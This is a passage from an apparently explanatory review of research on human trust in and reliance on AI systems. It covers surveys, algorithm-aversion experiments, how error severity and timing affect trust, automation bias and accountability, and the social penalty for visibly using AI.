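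Overall, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI systems, ranging from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. The share was 44 per cent for generative AI and 42 per cent for AI in human resources, but 52 per cent for AI in healthcare, which was the most trusted application in 42 of the countries. The result for healthcare suggests that higher stakes do not always reduce trust.

Gillespie and colleagues attribute its position to the benefits of more precise diagnosis and to people's trust in medical professionals. Many respondents may have pictured a doctor using the AI and correcting its mistakes. If so, their answers fit the sociotechnical view that people trust a tool together with the professionals around it, and the 52 per cent figure is little evidence of how many would take a dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice alone.

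Finland's position is surprising, because the Finns in Rannisto and Vainionpää's study thought a government agency's AI would probably be trustworthy. But a general question about AI systems leaves out who runs them, so people can't base their answers on trust in a particular institution. Willingness to share personal data also counted as part of trust in the survey, so someone could believe an AI system's answers and still score low because of privacy worries.

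When Gillespie and colleagues asked about management decisions such as hiring, promotion and pay, 45 per cent of people preferred humans to have 75 per cent of the say and AI 25 per cent. Only 12 per cent wanted AI to have more influence than humans. Most people would accept AI's help with such decisions as long as a person remains at least equally involved.

In a smaller survey for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science, rated their trust in ChatGPT for 11 tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. Summarising had the highest average, 3.05, followed by explaining at 3.02 and coding at 3.01. Problem-solving averaged 2.52, entertainment 2.22 and finding sources 2.19.

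In these ratings, students did not trust ChatGPT more when the stakes were lower. They trusted it less for entertainment than for coding, even though a bad joke harms nobody. They were probably rating how well they expected it to do each task. This also explains the low score for sources. One student at first trusted ChatGPT to gather information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

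Stakes came up when Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed four of the students. A computer science undergraduate they call Tom would not use ChatGPT for anything relatively important in his life, but he trusted it to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug." This is slightly too optimistic, since a correction can remove one bug and introduce another. But a failed correction usually leaves him where he started, and he can run the program to see whether it worked. His reasoning is as much about reversibility and how easily he can check the result as it is about accuracy.

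Students who trusted ChatGPT more to find sources also tended to trust it more in general. This correlation was modest, at 0.31, but stronger than for any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch see it as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. But it could simply mean that students who trust ChatGPT even with one of its worst tasks are more trusting people. They would be over-relying on it only if they used the references without looking them up, and the survey did not ask whether they did.

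Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their overall trust in it at 3.43 on average, compared with 2.85 for the rest. But trust was lower among students who said they understood how language models work, averaging 3.06, compared with 3.35 among those who said they did not or were unsure. Frequent use may build trust, but students who already trust a tool are also more likely to use it often.

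### Unchecked work

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures include everyone who answered anything other than "never". They fall to 42 and 31 per cent if we leave out those who answered "rarely".

The survey did not ask what the output was for, so even the lower figure for unchecked use does not measure over-reliance. An employee who skimmed an AI-written lunch invitation would give the same answer as one who skimmed an AI-written safety report.

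The figure for mistakes has no baseline either, since employees also make mistakes without AI. In organisations that used AI, 58 per cent of employees said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10 per cent said it had reduced them. Both sets of answers depend on what people noticed and were willing to admit. An employee who never checks for errors may honestly report none, so a low figure would not have been entirely reassuring.

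In their statistical models, Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who trusted AI more were more likely to use it but less likely to engage with it critically, for example by verifying its output or considering its limitations. Employees who knew more about AI used it more and were more critical of it. These are associations, but they suggest that if a company persuades its staff to trust AI without teaching them where it fails, staff could use it more and check it less.

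Widespread distrust of AI does not guarantee that people check its output. According to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*, only 30 per cent of Australians believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share in any country. Yet in the Australian results from the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57 per cent of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 59 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. Some of the sceptics may not use AI at work, so they may not be among the employees who skipped checking.

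Workplace pressures may explain some of this. Almost half the employees in the full survey worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and employees under more strain at work reported more careless use. Someone with only ten minutes to finish a report has less time to spare for checking it.

Gillespie and colleagues also found that 57 per cent had avoided revealing their use of AI or had presented AI-generated content as their own. This may spare an employee embarrassment, but it makes other people's checks less effective. A manager who believes a trusted colleague wrote a report may see no reason to check that its sources exist.

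### Higher stakes in financial advice

Unlike the other surveys, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) varied the stakes while asking people how far they trusted the same kind of advice. It included an experiment in which 285 adults in the United States each read about four people with financial decisions to make and rated a piece of advice for each person. Of the eight decisions used in the study, four had low stakes, such as whether to buy travel insurance, and four had larger or longer-lasting consequences, such as whether to go to graduate school.

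The decisions also differed in how much their outcomes depended on unpredictable events and in whether an established financial principle could show that the advice was good. For each decision, the researchers wrote the same recommendation in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner and an online community. Some participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a false label and some saw no label.

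Higher stakes made people more concerned that the advice could mislead someone or cause financial harm. On average, higher stakes also reduced trust by about 0.11 standard deviations and willingness to follow the advice by about 0.16. Both effects are small but statistically significant. People trusted the advice more, and were more willing to follow it, when there was an established principle for judging it.

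Mayer and colleagues expect stakes to change what people do rather than how much they trust, while Hoff and Bashir expect higher stakes to lower trust itself. In these results, trust and willingness to follow the advice both fell, which seems to favour Hoff and Bashir. But participants rated whether they "would trust this advice" if they were in the other person's situation, and some may have read that as asking whether they would follow it.

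Kapadia and colleagues also tested whether stakes changed how people's judgements of the advice affected their trust in it and their intention to rely on it. They found no significant change. After correcting for the number of tests, the p-values were .104 for trust and .737 for reliance, both above the usual cutoff of .05. This kind of test, called a moderation test, does not measure whether stakes lower trust on average.

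Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people's trust rating starts at 6 and falls by half a point for each point of concern about safety. If their concern averages 2 for a low-stakes decision and 4 for a high-stakes one, their trust averages 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Higher stakes have lowered trust by a point, but there is no moderation, because each point of concern still lowers trust by half a point. Moderation would mean that the same concern lowered trust more when the stakes were high, perhaps by a full point for each point of concern.

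The results of Kapadia and colleagues resemble the case without moderation. People facing a high-stakes decision had more concerns, and the effect of stakes on trust disappeared once the researchers accounted for those concerns and the other judgements of the advice. The absence of moderation is less certain for trust than for reliance, because the p-value for trust would have been about .04 before the correction. A larger study might find that stakes change how people weigh their concerns.

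The writing style of the advice affected people's judgements even though the recommendation stayed the same. When participants compared all three versions of the advice on a new decision, 47 per cent ranked the financial planner's style first and 24 per cent preferred the AI assistant's. Only 7 per cent said the source shown had influenced their ranking. An AI model can easily imitate a planner's measured tone, so users who rely on tone to decide when to check could be least careful when a mistake is well written.

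The participants risked none of their own money, and they reported what they would do rather than doing it. Each level of stakes also included only four decisions, which differed in more than their consequences. Choosing between graduate school and a job involves a person's ambitions and family as well as their savings, so a participant may distrust the advice because the stakes seem too high or because they think no adviser could know enough about someone's life to answer.

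## Experiments that vary the stakes and the errors

Researchers have varied the stakes, as Kapadia and colleagues did, as well as how often a system errs, how severe its errors are and when they happen. Some also paid people based on their choices, so participants had at least a little to lose.

### Giving up on the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to predict how successful business students had been, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose either the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each forecast within five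 percentiles of the right answer.

People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it predict more accurately than they did. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same overall effect when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so it was not just a preference for their own forecasts.

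Watching the model lowered people's confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Watching their own mistakes lowered their confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance. Most participants who ended up equally confident in both chose the human.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because the model was not very good. It would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so it missed the target more than four times in five. But switching to their own forecasts was a mistake, because those would have earned them $1.38.

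The wrong choice cost people only 40 cents on average, which some might happily pay to use their own judgement. But the pay was the same in every group, so it can't explain why watching the model changed people's choices. The experiment also made people commit to one forecaster for all ten predictions. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

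### Meal plans and prison sentences

*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) varied the stakes but not the errors. Each of the 320 participants read descriptions of two decisions involving AI, one about a customer's meal plan and the other about a convicted person's prison sentence. The descriptions also varied in six other ways, such as whether anyone could find out why the model had made a recommendation. Participants then rated each decision-making process on scales from 1 to 4.

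| Average rating | Meal plan | Prison sentence | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.4 | 2.0 | .08 |
| Technical competence | 2.7 | 2.2 | .15 |
| Liking for the process | 2.4 | 1.9 | .12 |
| Reliability | 2.6 | 2.6 | below .01 |

Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the stakes explain, after accounting for the other features. Ashoori and Weisz call the first three effects large, but only the effect on competence is large by the benchmarks they cite, which are .06 for a medium effect and .14 for a large one.

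The reliability questions asked about consistency, meaning whether the process would always make the same recommendation under the same conditions and whether its decisions would be consistent from one person to the next. A model that gives every burglar the same unjust sentence is reliable in this sense. The results therefore don't show that people thought the AI would be right equally often in both cases and trusted it less with prison sentences only because more was at stake. Evidence of that would support Mayer and colleagues' view that people weigh risk separately from their opinion of the other party.

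The competence questions come closer to measuring expected accuracy, and those ratings fell. But one of them asked whether AI was appropriate for the task, and someone could believe that the software worked perfectly and still consider it inappropriate for prison sentences. Because only some ratings fell, we can tell that high stakes did not make people doubt everything about the AI, but not whether people expected more errors.

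People may also have included the stakes in what they meant by "trustworthy". One participant said the meal planning process seemed trustworthy because the worst that could happen was a meal the customer wouldn't enjoy. That reason concerns the consequences of an error rather than its likelihood. If many people use the word this way, trustworthiness ratings will fall as the stakes rise, even when people's opinion of the system stays the same.

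Sentencing also differs from meal planning in more than its stakes. Some participants objected that AI lacks the empathy to sentence anyone, or that it would repeat past injustices because it had learned from them. Nobody mentioned empathy or morality when discussing meal planning. A low-stakes task that required empathy might also have received low ratings.

*The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in trust between tasks that are hard to explain by stakes. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, then asked 280 Italians to rate imaginary AI systems for insurance, medicine and personal relationships. Trust was highest for insurance and lowest for relationships (F = 208.38, p < .001 for the effect of domain). If people had judged only by the possible harm, medicine would probably have come last.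 Participants may have thought that AI is better at calculating risks than at understanding couples.

Before giving their ratings, each participant read one of three texts: a history of AI, a technical account of its abilities or, for comparison, a recipe for tiramisu. Which text they read had no clear effect on trust (F = 1.60, p = .203). But when Ashoori and Weisz told participants that information about a model's training and testing would be available, its average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.0 to 2.4. That difference was as large as the one between decisions about prison sentences and decisions about meals. Unlike a history of AI, test results for a particular insurance system would give people a reason to expect that system to be right.

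### Choosing the less accurate expert

Researchers can separate the effect of the stakes from doubts about accuracy by telling participants how accurate each option is. In 2020, Filiz, Judek and colleagues did this with 143 German students for *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. The students imagined running a business that could use either an algorithm with a 70 per cent success rate or a human expert with a 60 per cent rate. A card drawn from a pack with the same odds determined whether the service succeeded, and the students earned €4 if it did. Choosing the expert therefore cost them 40 cents on average.

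Each student considered one of six services. Failure could be grave in three of them (driving passengers, reading medical scans and assessing criminal case files) but not in the other three (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather). In the grave scenarios, 49.3 per cent of students chose the expert, compared with 29.2 per cent in the others (p = .014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the reverse, because they thought people would pay more attention to the odds when the stakes were higher.

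Under the expected-cost rule, this pattern is a mistake. If success is worth V and failure loses L, the algorithm is worth 0.7V − 0.3L on average and the expert 0.6V − 0.4L. The algorithm is better by 0.1(V + L), so its advantage grows with the possible loss. If V and L are both 10, choosing the expert gives up an average of 2 units, but if L is 1,000, it gives up 101. High stakes are a good reason to check any answer, but not to prefer a source that is wrong more often.

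This assumes that the students believed the success rates. They knew the odds in the card game, but in the scenarios they may have answered partly from experience of real life, where computers have forecast the weather for decades and driverless cars are newer. The scenarios also differed less in seriousness than the researchers intended. On average, students rated the seriousness of choosing recipes at 7.87 out of 10, compared with 8.68 for criminal case files.

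Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a single task in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (2026). They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant and a computer program, again with success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. Half read that the decision would hardly affect the company's profits, and half that a failure could destroy the company. Of the students with little at stake, 17.3 per cent chose the consultant, compared with 30.7 per cent of those with the company at stake.

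This is better evidence about stakes, but the p-value was .056, just above the usual cutoff. The effect also came entirely from the 99 business students, among whom 11.5 per cent chose the consultant when little was at stake and 36.2 per cent when the company was (p = .008). The published totals imply that the other 51 students went slightly the other way (7 out of 23 and 6 out of 28), but with groups this small, that could easily be chance. Business students may also have thought about how they would justify a failure to their bosses, who might more readily forgive a manager for following a respected consultant than for following a program.

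Filiz, Judek and colleagues cite an experiment by Renier and colleagues in which the seriousness of an algorithm's error made no difference to how strongly people wanted the algorithm improved. This result doesn't rule out an effect of stakes on whether people would use the algorithm, because people can want a faulty program fixed even when its errors are minor.

### One false alarm in 14 images

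*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied both the stakes and the severity of the error. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine working as either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting teenagers from harmful content. Each person saw 14 images labeled by an AI classifier, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned whether it was correct.

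The classifier made at most one mistake, which was always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake came first, last, at a random point or not at all. It was either severe or minor, as rated by an earlier group of 117 people. The two settings, two levels of severity and four timings made 16 conditions, with about 23 people in each. At the end, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages for both settings together.

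| When the mistake came | Severe mistake | Minor mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No mistake | 3.40 | 3.26 |

People who saw the classifier make a minor mistake trusted it about as much as people who saw no mistakes, regardless of when the mistake came. A severe mistake lowered trust. One participant complained that the classifier had made only one mistake, "but it was a really big one." Trust fell most when the severe mistake came last.

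Severity (F = 4.28, p = .039), timing (F = 6.90, p < .001) and their interaction (F = 4.34, p = .005) all had statistically significant effects. Timing mattered more when the mistake was severe, but this interaction weakened (p = .08) when Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no mistake. They report a partial η² of .04 for severity, but their F value implies about .01, which is a small effect. The two groups in the bottom row of the table saw no mistake, yet their ratings differ by 0.14, which shows how much ratings can vary by chance.

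Freel and colleagues write in their abstract that the order of outputs can influence people "especially in 'low-risk' contexts", but their results do not support this. Compared with no mistake, a severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting (p = .0003) and by 0.55 points in the social media setting (p = .34). Only the military result was significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. This doesn't prove that timing mattered more in the military setting either, because a direct test found no sign that the effect of timing differed between the settings (p = .63), even when severity was added to the comparison (p = .58).

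Freel and colleagues found that the setting by itself had no significant effect on trust (p = .116), whereas Ashoori and Weisz found lower trust when the stakes were higher. The studies' designs may explain the different results. Ashoori and Weisz's participants each rated both a meal plan and a prison sentence, so they could compare the two. Freel and colleagues' participants each saw only one setting, and someone who has thought only about social media may use the middle of the scale just as a military operator would.

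If the classifier has a fixed error rate, one mistake in 14 images is the same evidence about that rate wherever it occurs. But if the classifier might have just developed a fault, a mistake on the last image is more worrying than one followed by 13 correct answers, so people may have been partly right to care about timing. A moderator who saw a mistake on the first image said they had thought the tool was bad at first and surprisingly good later. Freel and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this sensitivity to timing by arranging for a session to end with accurate answers.

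### Paying for a tool that makes mistakes

People can rate their trust in an AI tool without risking any money. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) instead asked 577 people in the United States to bid money to use one. Participants first watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from an imaginary user's prompts and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid to use it on new diagrams, with a prize of $0.50 for each one it drew correctly.

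The bidding rule gave people a reason to bid what they thought using the tool was worth. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Anyone who bid less kept their money. Suppose a participant values using the tool at 30 cents. Her best bid is 30, because if she bids 20 she will miss out when the price is 25, and if she bids 40 she may have to pay 35.

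Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid the prize multiplied by the probability of success. Dividing the average bids by the prize therefore gives a rough idea of how often people expected to succeed.

| Errors in ten demonstrations | Success rate people saw | Average bid | Bid divided by prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

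More errors led to lower bids, and both decreases were statistically significant (p = .009 and p = .028). Su (2026), in *When Errors Cut Both Ways*, found a similar pattern in trust ratings after people classified 36 restaurant reviews with AI help, but those differences were not significant.

The bids in Anthis and colleagues' experiment look too low, particularly for the best tool, but we can't conclude from them that people under-relied on it. Participants who expected it to succeed 90 per cent of the time should have bid 45 cents. The comparison between 90 and 54 per cent is only rough, because participants' success also depended on their own prompts, whereas somebody else had written the prompts in the demonstrations. A participant could believe the tool was excellent and still doubt her ability to describe a complicated diagram. She might also dislike gambling or want some reward for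 the effort of writing.

The differences between the groups are more informative, since participants in every group had to write their own prompts. The success rate they saw fell by 40 percentage points from the best tool to the worst, but their bids fell by the equivalent of only 12. This could be sensible if people already had an opinion about AI. If a participant's past experience counts for as much as 23 attempts, ten demonstrations bring the total to 33. Her estimate then falls by 4 in 33, or about 12 percentage points, when four more of them fail. Someone who had never used AI should lower her estimate by more.

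Anthis and colleagues also tested whether errors on easy tasks do more damage than errors on hard ones. AI can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard, and the researchers expected this to make a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were $0.23 when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and $0.25 when they were on the most complex, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .161). But errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general opinion of how useful AI was to them more than errors on hard ones did (p = .036).

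One explanation is that the pattern was easy to learn. Once people notice that a tool fails on all the simplest diagrams, they know when to avoid it. Random failures might damage trust more because people can't predict them. Participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI did bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

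### When one system's error counts against others

An error by one AI system can also affect trust in others. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments comparing reactions to errors by AI and by people. Participants were more inclined to expect errors from other AI systems after an AI error than from other people after a comparable human error. This seems to be because they thought AI was inflexible and could not learn from its mistakes.

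Such caution is reasonable when two products share a model. If two apps use the same model to read labels and one misreads "6mg" as "8mg", the other may well do the same. It makes less sense to distrust a navigation system because a chatbot invented a court case. The plant operators in Lee and See's review distinguished between a faulty controller and independent ones, but they could watch each controller at work. Most people don't know which AI products share a model, so they have less information for deciding which ones to distrust.

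In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong found in an experiment with 250 people that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were severe or minor. But being angry is different from losing confidence. A customer might be furious with a careless waiter and still expect good service from the next one, yet shrug when a restaurant's ordering software gets a meal wrong and then avoid ordering software everywhere. If so, a company that measured only complaints would underestimate the harm an AI error had done to it.

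### Deferring to a bad adviser

In the experiments so far, people mostly became warier of AI after errors or when the stakes rose. Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, instead found that people trusted AI too much. In a simulation, participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their performance became substantially worse.

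A calculation with invented numbers shows how much random advice can reduce accuracy. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time without help. The robot's advice will match her answer half the time, and in those cases she stays 70 per cent accurate. In the other half, if she changes her mind two times in three, she will be right only 43 per cent of the time. Her overall accuracy falls to about 57 per cent.

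Freel and colleagues cite a similar, older result from Parasuraman and Riley's review, in which people kept relying on an automatic engine monitor even after it had failed catastrophically in a simulation. So high stakes do not reliably make people cautious about machines, even when they know what an error could do.

Holbrook and colleagues' results may contradict those of Freel and colleagues less than they seem to. About half of Freel and colleagues' participants, and all of Holbrook and colleagues', took on military roles in which a mistake could kill someone. But Freel and colleagues revealed the right answer after every image, so their participants knew when the classifier had failed. A person who is unsure what she saw can't easily tell whether a robot that disagrees with her is wrong. She may take its disagreement as evidence that she was mistaken, especially if she assumes that nobody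 would give her a robot that guesses. People may trust a machine less after errors they can see, but defer to it when they can't see its errors. This would also fit the behavior of the blind users who caught an impossible expiry date on a salad but accepted wrong readings of a microwave panel.

The two experiments also measured different things. Freel and colleagues asked for ratings of trust, while Holbrook and colleagues recorded whether people changed their decisions. A person could rate a machine poorly and still follow it when unsure.

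### Can imagined stakes stand in for real ones?

The serious consequences in these experiments, such as prison in Ashoori and Weisz's and a company's failure in the two by Filiz and colleagues, were imaginary. At most, participants stood to lose a few dollars or euros, and the amount did not depend on how serious the task was supposed to be. In the 2026 experiment by Filiz and colleagues, a successful decision earned €1 whether it made a small difference to profits or saved the company. None of these experiments compared people who had little to lose with people who had a lot to lose.

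Experiments with imagined stakes can still show which tasks people consider suitable for AI. They can also show that a description of the consequences can change a choice even when the odds and the pay stay the same. This matters because people often have only a description to go on when they choose tools, vote on regulations or accept a hospital's procedures.

Experiments with imagined stakes are a poorer guide to what people do when they are in danger. Someone imagining a prison sentence doesn't feel afraid, and can say a judge should decide without having to find a judge or pay for an appeal. Real danger might make people check more carefully, or it might leave them too rushed or frightened to check at all. Some of the Finns interviewed about the Covid app had installed it quickly because of the danger. So we can't correct for imagined stakes by assuming people would be more careful in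 real danger.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues doubt that paying €8 instead of €4 for a success in the serious scenarios would have changed their results. They are probably right about such small sums, since each student saw only one scenario and had nothing to compare the payment with. But a wrong reading of a medical scan can harm a patient far more than losing €8 would, and a result that holds for both payments may not hold when the stakes are that high.

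These experiments also didn't let people get an answer from the AI and then check it, which is what the woman with the photo app does most often on important tasks. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose between a model and a person, and so did Filiz and colleagues in both of their experiments. Anthis and colleagues let people pay for the tool or do without it. A student who picked the expert for medical scans might have preferred to use the algorithm and have the expert review its results, so she may not be averse to algorithms at all.

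Researchers could vary small, real stakes and let participants check the AI's answers. Suppose they gave each participant $30 and an AI tool that was wrong one time in ten, and charged $1 for a check that always found the error. Acting on a wrong answer would cost some participants $2 and others $30. Without checking, the first group would lose 20 cents on average, so they should not pay for the check, while the second group would lose $3, so they should. If both groups checked equally often, that would be strong evidence that people do not adjust their reliance to the stakes, whatever they say about using AI for meal plans or prison sentences.

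Even a $30 stake is trivial compared with the wrong dose of a medicine. No ethics committee would let researchers put people's health at risk to see whether they check an AI's output, so evidence about the most serious errors has to come from people who already face them.

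## Experiments that vary the social setting

Researchers use the word "social" for several things. Suppose the woman with the photo app is having dinner with her family. Her sister may be watching her use the app, or may have to deal with its mistakes. The woman may ask the app for advice about a quarrel with her sister, which is a question about people rather than objects. Or the app may tell the whole table that her sister's dress is unflattering, which breaks a social norm even if everyone privately agrees. People may respond differently in each of these situations, so we can learn little about one from evidence about another.

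### Answering for the result

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

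The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they could have caught every one by looking at another part of the screen. Students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

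In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a remedy by making some participants expect to have to justify their actions. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had reported less bias among people who felt accountable.

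In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an automated decision aid. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. The accountable students seem to have made up for the worse aid by relying on it less or checking it more.

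Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator had no significant effect on it. Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator for their flights, so being accountable to an experimenter as well may have made little difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious pilots who would have done so anyway.

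Having someone else present is not enough to make people accountable. In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with one student as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both members of a pair were supposed to monitor the gauges and map, but the pairs made as many errors as the students who flew alone. Neither telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made a significant difference. Students taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

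A hospital that adds a second nurse to check an AI system's output may gain less than it expects, because each nurse can assume that the other nurse or the system is checking. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do, much as a second nurse would have other patients.

Based on a review of research on human judgement, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that accountability is more effective when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. People who learn about it afterwards can only defend the decision they already made, and people who know their audience's opinion can simply agree with it.

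Wilkins also points out that in earlier automation experiments, an authority figure was in the room. In an experiment without one, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half of them expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting their data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how much they shared with the partner, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Those who believed that nobody was collecting their data may just have taken the game less seriously.

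### Being seen to use AI

The people in Skitka's accountability experiments had to answer for how well they performed. People face a different pressure when others can see how often they use AI, because those observers may think less of them for using it at all.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found experimental evidence of a social penalty for using AI at work. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) explains that observers may think people who use AI have made less effort, and so rate them as less competent and less motivated. If employees expect this, they have a reason to avoid AI even when it would improve their work.

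For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 workers in the United States through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and paid them $10 to sort images into categories. After each answer, they saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer to match it. A human resources specialist would then review their results, and 30 per cent would be invited back to do the same job for $20.

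The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct. For some workers, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the workers would be if they repeated the job with the same AI.

Workers changed their answers to match the AI's 30.5 per cent of the time when these changes were private and 26.2 per cent when they were visible. Their accuracy was also lower when changes were visible, falling from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. Per 100 images, they made about four fewer changes and almost three more mistakes, so most of the changes they avoided would have corrected an error. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers when changes were visible, but those answers were no more accurate.

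These workers were relying too little on the AI, and they did not get better at choosing when to follow it. The effect remained in a third group, who knew that the specialist had also been assured of their good record on Upwork.

Almog let workers choose whether public feedback on their Upwork profiles would emphasise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also disclose whether their AI use was above or below average. They seem to have worried that following the AI often would make them look unsure of themselves.

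The workers were right to expect a penalty, at least from other workers. When Almog rehired some of them as evaluators, they marked a worker down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong. The evaluators' pay depended on how accurate their chosen worker would be in the next job. That job also had AI, so they had no need to worry about how workers who depended on it would do without it.

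People also avoid being seen to use AI even when no job depends on it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) gave 220 people a similar image task online and paid a $5 bonus if a randomly chosen answer was right. Everyone then had a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won. Half knew that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. Their AI use was 4.5 percentage points lower than the other half's, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

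That drop in accuracy cost each of them about 14 cents on average, and a little embarrassment can outweigh such a small expected loss. But the effect isn't limited to trivial sums. The workers on Upwork were competing for a $20 job and still used the AI less when the specialist could see it.

In the online experiment, being observed reduced AI use and accuracy more among participants from ethnic minorities than among white participants, but among the Upwork workers the effect was similar across demographic groups. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* (2026) argues that a difference is to be expected because observers may treat AI use by people from stigmatised groups as a cover for incompetence. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Almog's experiments don't settle it.

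### When an audience helps

An audience improved people's use of automation in Skitka's experiments and made it worse in Almog's, partly because of what the audience could see. Almog's Upwork workers all had to answer for their accuracy, but they used the AI less well when the specialist could also see how often they had followed it. An employer who wants people to check AI output could therefore hold them responsible for mistakes without reporting how often they accept its advice.

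Another reason is that the students in the flight simulation could easily check the AI against a gauge that was always right, while the Upwork workers could only look at the same image again. Without a reliable way to check, extra care is more likely to make people reject the AI's advice than to help them find its errors.

People may also hide their AI use if they can. Almog's participants could not hide it, because the software recorded every change, so they used the AI less. Outside an experiment, employees can often use a chatbot without telling anyone, as many of the workers surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues did. Almog cites a study by Ling and colleagues in which people under-reported their AI use even in a university survey. A manager's disapproval might therefore lead employees to hide their AI use rather than reduce it.

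An audience could also push people towards AI. Almog mentions evidence from Albright that an algorithm's recommendation may protect a judge's reputation if a decision turns out badly. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice takes the blame alone if that person commits another crime. Almog also cites a study by Grimon and Mills in which child protection workers made better decisions with an AI tool. Their managers had encouraged them to consult it in team meetings and trained them to recognise when they had information the tool lacked. Almog suggests that this encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using the tool, although the training could also explain the improvement.

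### When AI catches an expert's mistake

Many people get help from AI indirectly, through a doctor, lawyer or adviser who uses it. They may not know enough to check the advice, so they have to judge the expert, the AI and the combination of the two by what they can see.

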